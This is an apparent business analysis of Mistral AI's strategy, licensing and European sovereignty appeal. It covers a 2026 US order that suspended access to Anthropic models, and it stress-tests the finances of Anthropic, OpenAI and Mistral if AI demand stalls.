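Mistral's customers can download its models, run them in their own buildings, retrain them on their own data and keep using them whatever happens to Mistral. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners control. For some buyers, having this control matters more than Mistral's lag, which is probably seven to ten months. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* says Mistral is clearly behind in the race for the best model, but suggests that it could still find a market of its own.

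### What Mistral sells

| Product | Where it runs | What Mistral charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Models the customer runs itself | Customer's data centre or cloud account | A licence, if the model's terms require one |
| Forge (custom training) | Customer's chips or Mistral's | Software licence, data preparation and researchers' time |
| Hosted models | Servers in Europe or the United States | Text processed |
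| Computing capacity | Mistral's data centres | Rent or a commitment of several years |

Most customers run Mistral's models themselves, which lets a bank, for example, have a model read confidential files without sending them to another company. Medium 3.5, Mistral's main model until October 2026, needs only four GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one*. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, four GPUs would cost $100,000 to $160,000, a small sum for a bank. Large 4 has about eight times as many parameters and needs much more hardware. Some customers may stay with Medium 3.5, even though it is further behind the leading models than Large 4 is.

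Forge trains a model on a customer's own data. The usual alternative is to have a general model look up relevant documents for each question. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, says a small model can't match a large one on every topic, but customisation lets the buyer choose what it does well. The result can be a cheap model that is good at one job. Mistral says it has more than 100 custom models in production and has set up more than ten AI laboratories with customers.

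Futurum's *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* argues that custom training requires clean, well-organised data, which most companies lack. In Futurum's survey from the first half of 2026, 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organising existing data. Poor data limits the market for Forge, but it also creates paid work for Mistral's staff, who help customers prepare their data.

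Mistral sends some of its researchers to work inside customers' teams. VentureBeat compares this to the early years of Palantir, an American software company whose engineers adapted its products to each client's disorganised data. Customers who don't want to manage chips can use Mistral's hosted service. Since August 2026 they have been able to choose whether it processes their requests in Europe or the United States. Mistral is also testing a more expensive tier with guaranteed availability.

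### How downloadable models earn money

Mistral gives some models away. Large 3 and Small 4 have an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets even a large bank use them commercially for free. Mistral broke with this practice for Medium 3.5, whose licence allows free commercial use "with exceptions for companies with large revenue", according to Mistral AI's model page, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*.

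An earlier coding model, Devstral 2, had the same type of licence. Under Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), a company with revenue above $20 million a month can use the model only through Mistral's hosted service or with a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse to sell. The rule also covers versions that other people have modified. If the limit for Medium 3.5 is similar, all of Mistral's best-known customers are well above it.

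Large 4's licence is less restrictive for these customers, because it limits only companies that sell access to the model. Mistral therefore has to earn more from services if customers switch to Large 4, its strongest model. It charges for the Forge software even when customers train on their own chips, and it charges extra for data preparation and embedded researchers.

Free downloads also help Mistral find customers, because engineers can test a model before their employer buys anything. The Medium 3.5 page showed 90,921 downloads in one month. That figure indicates interest but is a poor measure of sales, since one company's computers may download the same model many times.

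Mistral needs more researchers for each new custom project, while a software company can serve another customer at little extra cost. Mistral's sales may therefore grow more slowly, and bring in less profit per euro, than those of a company that mainly sells access to one model.

### Who buys, and how much

Mistral had more than 100 large customers in February 2026 and more than 125 by September, when it named Airbus, ASML and HSBC among them. Even if its large customers accounted for all of its sales, they were paying less than $4 million a year each on average in February. With 125 customers, that average would have to more than double, to $8 million, for Mistral to reach its target of a $1 billion run rate.

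The shipping group CMA CGM pays far more than that. Sifted reported a five-year, €100 million contract under which Mistral would send a dedicated team to CMA CGM's headquarters in Marseille. The contract averages €20 million ($24 million) a year, about 6% of Mistral's February run rate. To spend that much on Medium 3.5 at its list price of $7.50 per million output tokens, CMA CGM would have to generate about 3 trillion tokens a year. It is therefore probably paying more for the team's work than for the volume of text.

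CMA CGM expected to invest about €500 million in AI over the same period, according to Multimodal, so Mistral's contract is only a fifth of the total. Like ASML, CMA CGM owns shares in Mistral, so its contract is weaker evidence of demand than one with a customer that owns none.

The evidence of actual use is better for CMA CGM than for most other customers. The contract covered customer service and fact-checking for the group's French media businesses. In August 2026 the group's chairman, Rodolphe Saadé, said that the technology was changing customer care and was being deployed in several regions. He gave no figures for money saved or questions answered. The number of custom models in production is also evidence of use, but the count is Mistral's own and does not measure how heavily customers rely on the models.

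Governments also buy from Mistral. The French armed forces ministry awarded it a framework agreement in January 2026. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the forces and related bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. The models will run on national infrastructure, and *Mistral* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes the agreement as one of Europe's first major purchases of sovereign AI.

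A framework agreement sets the terms for future orders, so signing one does not guarantee much revenue. The ministry did not announce a value. For comparison, Airbus won a framework contract worth up to €50 million to put AI into French weapons and communication systems (Airbus, 2025). If Mistral's agreement were worth €50 million and the ministry spent it all in one year, it would add about 15% to the February run rate. Mistral also has partnerships with the governments of Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia, according to The Decoder.

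In February, about 60% of Mistral's revenue came from Europe, or $240 million a year at its run rate. The other $160 million came from customers outside Europe, who had no reason to buy for the sake of European sovereignty. Some of them may share Europe's worry about American suppliers, and others may want models they can modify. In Mistral's August announcement, one customer, the American coding company Factory, praised the option of running various open models under regional controls.

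### Can US authorities reach European data?

The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, requires American technology companies to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if the data is stored in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

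The legal risk is real, but its size is uncertain. US authorities need a legal basis for each request, and companies can challenge orders in court. Encryption protects stored files when only the customer has the key. It helps less with AI, because a model normally has to process readable text.

Running a model on the customer's own machines removes most of this risk, because no American supplier holds the data. A model from any other country protects the data just as well, provided the machines don't send data out.

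Mistral's hosted service offers less protection than that. Mistral is French, but it does business in the United States, and US courts can claim authority over foreign companies that do. Its European service also allows "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the region. A customer worried about US law would have to check who those subcontractors are.

### The US order of June 2026

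Mensch had been warning for a year that foreign governments could switch off access to American AI. In a London speech in June 2025, he said that US companies held the "keys" to their models, according to 凤凰网科技's *美管制Anthropic正中对手下怀* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. He argued that a country must be able to turn such systems on and off itself.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. It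 therefore turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, three days after launching Fable 5.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic believed the concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that prevent a model from helping with dangerous tasks. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

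By several accounts, this was the first US export control on particular AI models rather than on chips. In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. The European Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

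On 26 June the government let a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed off (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government can bring the restrictions back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

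Anthropic and OpenAI were both affected. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Some European lawmakers called America's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

Mensch was right that a supplier's government can cut off a European customer within hours and without a public explanation. But the damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a company that lost Fable 5 could go back to an older Claude model. It would probably have lost no more capability that way than it would give up permanently by switching to Mistral.

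### Is a weaker model worth it as insurance?

Suppose a company gains €100 million a year from using the best AI models and would gain 10% less from Mistral's. Switching completely would cost it €10 million a year. If it stayed with an American supplier and lost all access for 19 days, it would lose about €5 million, so switching would pay off only if such interruptions happened at least twice a year. If the company could use an older model during an interruption, it would lose less each time, and interruptions would have to happen more often to justify switching.

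A long interruption changes the result. Losing access for a whole year would cost the company €100 million, so a 10% chance of that each year would justify the switch. It is unclear from the June order how likely that is. A customer who expects a lasting break between Europe and the United States will find Mistral much more attractive than one who expects occasional disputes.

The company could also protect itself against a long interruption for less money. It could keep using Claude for everyday work and have an open model ready on its own servers, so it wouldn't give up the best model in normal times. Mistral could then still win a contract, but a much smaller one.

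A company that wants a backup model could download a Chinese one that is stronger than Mistral's, such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A public body or defence ministry may refuse to use Chinese models for the security reasons that Mistral stresses, which leaves Mistral with fewer rivals in those markets.

### How independent is Mistral?

Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral offers models, software and computing that are fully independent of American companies. Mistral's Nvidia chips are the clearest exception, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries.

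A ban on chip sales would hurt Mistral's customers more slowly than the June order hurt Anthropic's. The chips Mistral has already installed would keep working, which would give customers time to adapt. But Mistral couldn't replace old machines or expand, so its plans for a gigawatt of capacity would stop. European control of the data centre therefore protects customers well from a sudden cut-off, but it would do little to help them in a long embargo.

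Mistral also sells some of its products through American cloud companies, and some of its services still run on their servers. Customers who choose these options face the same legal risk as other users of those clouds. Mistral says they have a choice, because they could instead run a model themselves or use its European capacity. That is a reasonable answer for a buyer who checks where the service runs, but it doesn't support the claim that everything Mistral sells is independent.

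Mistral's American shareholders include Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and funds managed by BlackRock. An investor with a small stake can't normally demand customers' data, so American shareholding is a weaker objection than the one about chips. A takeover would be more serious, but the French government can review and block foreign purchases of companies in sensitive technologies.

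American companies have responded to European worries with local services. OpenAI began offering business customers data storage in Europe in 2025. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own staff and management. These services may satisfy a buyer whose main concern is European privacy law. They offer less protection against US orders, because American companies still own them.

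Another solution came from Austria, which urged the EU after the June order to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Moving the servers to Europe would not have been enough in June, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were. Europe would also need legal and practical control of the model itself, which the US government would probably resist.

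Mistral defines sovereignty as control over data, models, computing power and the finished system. By that definition, a customer that runs an open model on its own machines has considerable control, even though the chips are American. The customer can also leave Mistral easily. Mistral promises that customers are "never locked into a single vendor", which helps it win contracts but makes it harder to raise prices later.

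### How large is the market?

More than 80% of the EU's digital services come from foreign suppliers, most of them American. If European companies moved even a small part of their spending on these services to Mistral, its sales could grow many times over. In a Gartner survey published in November 2025, 61% of technology managers in Western Europe said geopolitics would make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers.

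Actual spending has changed less. Synergy, another research firm, estimated in July 2025 that European companies held about 15% of Europe's cloud market, a share that had barely changed since 2022 despite years of political concern. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70%. Both the estimate and the survey came before the June order.

In February 2026, Gartner forecast that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from about $7 billion in 2025 to nearly $13 billion in 2026. If Mistral reaches a $1 billion revenue run rate and Europe still provides 60% of it, its $600 million of European sales would equal about 5% of the 2026 total. This is a rough guide to Mistral's share, because the forecast includes ordinary computing as well as AI and leaves out products such as custom training. American companies are also competing for this spending.

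Procurement rules limit how far governments can favour Mistral. The EU and the United States have signed a World Trade Organization agreement on public purchasing, so for many large contracts a ministry cannot reject an American bidder just for being American. The ministry can demand protection from foreign law, as France does for sensitive government data in the cloud, and it has more freedom in defence. Mistral's best public-sector opportunities are therefore likely to be in security and other sensitive work, where an American company would struggle to meet the conditions.

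Customers do not seem to pay more per token for a European model. According to Glover, Medium 3.5 costs $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $1.74 for the larger version of China's DeepSeek-V4. Glover describes low prices as part of Mistral's appeal. Buyers do accept a less capable model, and they may also pay more for each finished task, as with the preview of Large 4.

How much a model's general ability matters depends on the work. A model that answers questions about delayed shipments doesn't need to solve research problems in physics, and training on the shipping company's own records may help it more than higher general ability would. General ability matters more in software development, because developers notice when a model fails and can easily compare it with another. Mistral's customers are therefore most likely to stay with it for routine work on private data and to buy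 American models for their hardest problems.

That market can support a company of Mistral's present size and probably a larger one. To reach a $1 billion run rate, Mistral would need the equivalent of 42 contracts the size of CMA CGM's. The 200 MW of capacity it wants by the end of 2027 is harder to fill. At the rate Mensch expects, that capacity would need to bring in about $4 billion a year, the equivalent of about 170 such contracts. Mistral has little more than 125 large customers, and most of them pay far less than CMA CGM. Much of the difference would have to come from customers such as Microsoft, which want Mistral's chips more than its models.

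## What happens to each company if demand for AI falls short?

If sales stopped growing for a year, Anthropic could pay its bills from cash, OpenAI would depend on raising more money, and Mistral could probably get through the year by halting its expansion. All three have to order capacity before they know how much revenue it will bring in, because a data centre takes one to two years to build. Contracts signed in late 2026 are for customers the companies hope to have in 2028.

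### Planning for weak growth

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a New York Times conference in December 2025 that he did not know whether the company's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years. He said Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little computing and could go bankrupt if it bought too much.

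Amodei plans around roughly the 10th percentile of growth, a result Anthropic expects to beat nine times out of ten. The Decoder reports that the company buys an amount of computing it thinks it could still pay for in that case. Amodei added that profit margins determine how large an error Anthropic can survive.

In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example. Suppose Anthropic expected tenfold growth to continue and ordered $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027. Anthropic would go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion, or if the growth arrived a year late.

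Capacity that customers don't need still has some value to a developer, because researchers can train models on it. In another of Amodei's examples, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of that capacity to earn $150 billion from customers, for a profit of $50 billion. If sales were half as large, the company would have more computing for research but would lose $25 billion.

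In 2026 Anthropic made the opposite mistake and ordered too little computing capacity. Its annualised revenue reached $68 billion in the third quarter, well above the $50 billion Amodei had mentioned, and it had to rent extra capacity at short notice. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed this mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

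Cape Fear Advisors compared the prices that suppliers disclose. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million per megawatt per year, three-year contracts more than $20 million, and contracts of five years or longer between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The contracts cover different chips and customers, so length explains only part of the difference in price. But if Anthropic had paid half as much for its short-term capacity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion that quarter.

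### Who can cancel

About $441 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts are non-cancellable, according to both Tully and AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, according to Sean. These cancellation rights would not help Anthropic if its suppliers delivered on time but it had too few customers.

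Another $218 billion is partly cancellable. For example, after an initial period, Anthropic can end its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice, during which it would pay about $9 billion.

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily. Businesses that pay by usage brought in about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of its contracts allow customers to cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June it had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, equal to about eight weeks of sales at the third-quarter pace. It now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts that can't be cancelled. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers each spending at least $100,000 a year, so it could lose a few without much harm, but a price war or a better competing model could affect thousands of them at once.

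Far less is known about whether OpenAI could cancel its contracts. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts and found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of that. The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, is partly cancellable.

If OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers would bear much of the loss. Oracle warned in its 2026 annual report that if major customers failed to pay or renew, it could be left with expensive data centres that are hard to rent to anyone else. In November Oracle said its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That apparently means Oracle has the money to build the capacity, but OpenAI might still be unable to pay for it.

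Mistral has not published the terms of its Swedish lease, its chip loan or its agreement with Microsoft. The only public term favours Mistral, because customers who buy European Compute Units (ECUs) cannot leave for about five years.

| Company | Can it cancel its computing contracts? | Can its customers leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $441 billion non-cancellable, $218 billion partly cancellable | Most can, with little or no notice |
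| OpenAI | Unknown for $688 billion, partly for $42.4 billion | Not published |
| Mistral | Not published | ECU buyers cannot for about five years; Microsoft's terms are unknown |

### A stress test: one year without growth

The calculations below assume that each company's sales stay at their latest known pace for a year and that it does not cut its spending. They are not forecasts.

Anthropic would sell $67.8 billion of services. It owes $70.7 billion under its purchase and lease contracts in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Excluding the donation charge, its other costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year. That would leave a shortfall of about $26 billion. Anthropic has about $249 billion, including the money it raised in November, so it would finish the year with roughly $223 billion.

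Several flat years would be much more dangerous, because the payments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic would then lose about $72 billion a year and run out of money in late 2030. If sales fell by half and stayed there, it would run out in mid-2029. Amodei's rule therefore still seems to hold until about 2030 if his pessimistic case is no growth, but not if it is a lasting fall in sales. Anthropic would also have to stop signing new contracts.

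OpenAI's annualized revenue has already been flat at about $50 billion for two months (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% higher than its earlier forecast. If the 2027 forecast assumes sales of $70 billion and OpenAI sells only $50 billion, it would use up $60 billion that year with the same spending.

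OpenAI does not publish its cash balance, but its fundraising allows a rough estimate. It raised $122 billion by March 2026 and about $11 billion more by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Subtracting the $45 billion leaves $88 billion, or $53 billion if Amazon is still holding back the conditional part of its investment. At $60 billion a year, the money would last 11 to 18 months, or longer if OpenAI had substantial savings at the start of 2026.

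The test for Mistral has to rely on assumptions. If Mistral repays its $830 million chip loan over five years at 8% interest, it will owe $208 million a year. Spreading the cost of the Swedish project over five years adds $284 million a year. Mistral budgeted 1 billion for research in 2026, or about $1.2 billion if that figure is in euros. In that case, these costs total $1.7 billion a year, which is $0.7 billion more than sales if Mistral has reached its $1 billion target and $1.3 billion more if sales are still at February's level.

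| Over one flat year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $67.8 billion | $50 billion | $0.4–1.0 billion |
| Computing payments | $70.7 billion | Not published | $0.5 billion (assumed terms) |
| Other costs | $23 billion | Not published | $1.2 billion (research only) |
| Shortfall | $26 billion | $40–60 billion | $0.7–1.3 billion |
| Money available | $249 billion | $53–88 billion (rough estimate) | Up to $3.4 billion from the September round |

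Mistral's September funding round could cover its shortfall for two and a half to five years. The money would probably run out sooner, because the table leaves out sales staff, electricity and the rent on its French sites, although the research budget may include some computing. Spending the round on the shortfall would also leave Mistral with nothing to build the rest of the 200 MW of capacity it wants by the end of 2027.

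### How quickly do chips lose value?

Companies normally assume that each new generation of chips makes the previous one less valuable. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that big technology companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years.

Contrary to that warning, rents for Nvidia's H100 rose in 2026. The chip went on sale in September 2022. Four years later it rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. By late November its rent had risen almost 60% in a year (星島日報, *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026). At $3.28 an hour, an H100 rented around the clock would earn about $28,700 a year, roughly the price of a new GPU.

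A shortage of newer chips probably explains most of this. In September, Nvidia's newer B200 cost about twice as much per hour as an H100, while Epoch AI rates the closely related GB200 at 2.5 times the H100's speed. Customers were therefore paying at least as much per calculation on the H100, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily get the B200.

Ornn Data (2026) gives a more lasting reason in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, arguing that cheap open-weight models create demand for older chips because companies can run the models cheaply on rented hardware. Ornn runs a trading platform for AI computing, so it benefits if investors trust old chips to hold their value. The argument is encouraging for Mistral, which makes open-weight models and could run them on its own ageing machines.

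Big customers also appear to abandon old chips when they can. Microsoft plans to leave a 2023 agreement to rent now-outdated Nvidia hardware from Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026). But one CoreWeave customer rented the even older A100 again for three years.

The GPU shortage may be ending. In the week to 28 November, the rent for a B300, the GPU in Mistral's newest machines, fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, although the B200's rose 4.7% (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the same period. One month's prices are weak evidence of what chips will rent for in 2030, when Mistral may still be repaying its loan.

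For now, Mistral's chips could support its loan even if rents fell a long way. At $10.85 an hour each, its 13,800 GB300s would earn $1.3 billion a year if it rented out all of them all the time. It would earn less in practice, because it uses many of the chips itself and could not rent out the rest at full price all year. But it needs only $1.72 per chip-hour to meet the assumed loan payment, plus the cost of power and space.

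Anthropic can spread the risk over several suppliers and generations of chips. Most of Mistral's computing power comes from one generation of chips at one site, so a fall in that chip's value would affect nearly everything it owns. The Vera Rubin chips due in Sweden in 2027 could lower its value, since other companies will be installing them too.

### Risks particular to Mistral

Late delivery would be especially harmful in a weak market. An ECU customer whose contract price was above the market price would have a good reason to use any delay to leave or renegotiate. Mistral has not said whether its contracts allow this, but Anthropic has that right with Microsoft. Delays are common even for the largest companies. In October Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents would arrive later than planned. At Mistral's Bruyères site, the chips started running later than the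 date Fluidstack had promised before it withdrew.

Mistral may also have to pay more for its next loan, since the interest rate can depend on who the borrower's customers are. Cape Fear Advisors reports that IREN, which builds data centres and rents out AI computing, pays about 7.1% on borrowing for a Microsoft contract and 9.0% on borrowing for customers with weaker credit. On a five-year loan of €1 billion, the higher rate adds only about €12 million a year. Mistral's plans would suffer far more if a bank refused to lend or lent half as much.

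Customers with weaker credit also pay more in advance. Under IREN's recent contracts, customers pay 45–55% of the cost of the GPUs before work starts, compared with about a third for Microsoft. If banks became cautious, Mistral might have to ask its ECU customers for similar payments, and fewer companies would sign.

Mistral has only five named ECU customers, plus Microsoft, so losing one could use up a bank's whole safety margin. ASML is both a customer and a large shareholder, so if it ran into trouble, Mistral could lose an order and an investor together.

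The average price of using AI models fell 39% between October and November 2026 while usage rose 79%, so total spending grew only 8% (EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026)). Some of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models. A company that cuts its prices by 39% needs 64% more usage to keep its sales level. Mistral is exposed to falling prices because other companies can run many of its models and charge less. But its custom training and consulting work depends less on these prices, and heavier usage creates demand for the chips it rents out.

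### The market fall of autumn 2026

Financing conditions changed within weeks that autumn. On 8 October, when the Financial Times published its lower figure for OpenAI's run rate, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6%, although Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the timing does not prove the cause. By 22 November, Nvidia had lost almost half its value since the October high. Investors were worried about AI spending and tighter regulation after the Democrats won the US midterm elections.

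OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but it cut the target to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in December, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). Investors complained about its opaque accounts and how fast it was using up cash. Its latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, about 24 times Anthropic's, based on figures in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

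Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were evidently still willing to fund an AI developer whose accounts they could read. But they valued it at $1.5 trillion, well below the expected range of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion that Tully had reported three weeks earlier.

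Mistral closed its €3 billion round in September, before the fall. If investors now valued it at a quarter less, it would need to sell about 19% of the company to raise the same amount, instead of 14%. Borrowing could also become harder. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little immediate risk for the large cloud providers but thinks companies focused on selling computing are more exposed if shortages ease, because they depend on expensive finance and constant demand (EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026)). Mistral is becoming more like those companies as it sells more of its capacity.

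### Would a surplus of computing help Mistral?

Mistral's small commitments limit what it can lose. The Swedish project and the chip loan total $2.25 billion, about two thirds of what it raised in September. Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts are worth about 1.8 times its cash. If demand collapsed, Mistral could in principle pay for its idle machines and keep operating, while Anthropic would have to find new money or renegotiate with its suppliers.

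A surplus would also make training cheaper. Renting enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost Mistral about $840 million at SpaceX's estimated price. If rents halved, Mistral would save $420 million.

The same fall would reduce what Mistral earns from its own data centres. Mensch expects a site to bring in about $20 million per megawatt per year and cost about $10 million. His revenue figure is already higher than the $9.7 million to $18.7 million that suppliers receive under contracts of five years or longer, about the length of an ECU. At the bottom of that range, Mistral would not quite cover its costs. It can earn more than a supplier that only rents out chips, because it also sells models and support, but a general fall in prices would quickly reduce its margin.

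Whether a fall in rents would lose Mistral more than it saves depends on how much capacity the company sells in advance. At Mensch's rate, 200 MW would earn $4 billion a year. If ECU customers and Microsoft had committed to three quarters of that capacity at fixed prices and rents then halved, Mistral would lose $500 million a year on the remaining quarter, slightly more than it would save on one very large training run. If it had sold only half in advance, it would lose $1 billion a year.

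The timing of a shortfall matters as much. If demand fell short in early 2027, Mistral could build more cheaply or rent capacity instead, because it has yet to buy most of the chips for its 200 MW. By 2029, it would already have paid full price for them and would still owe the banks.
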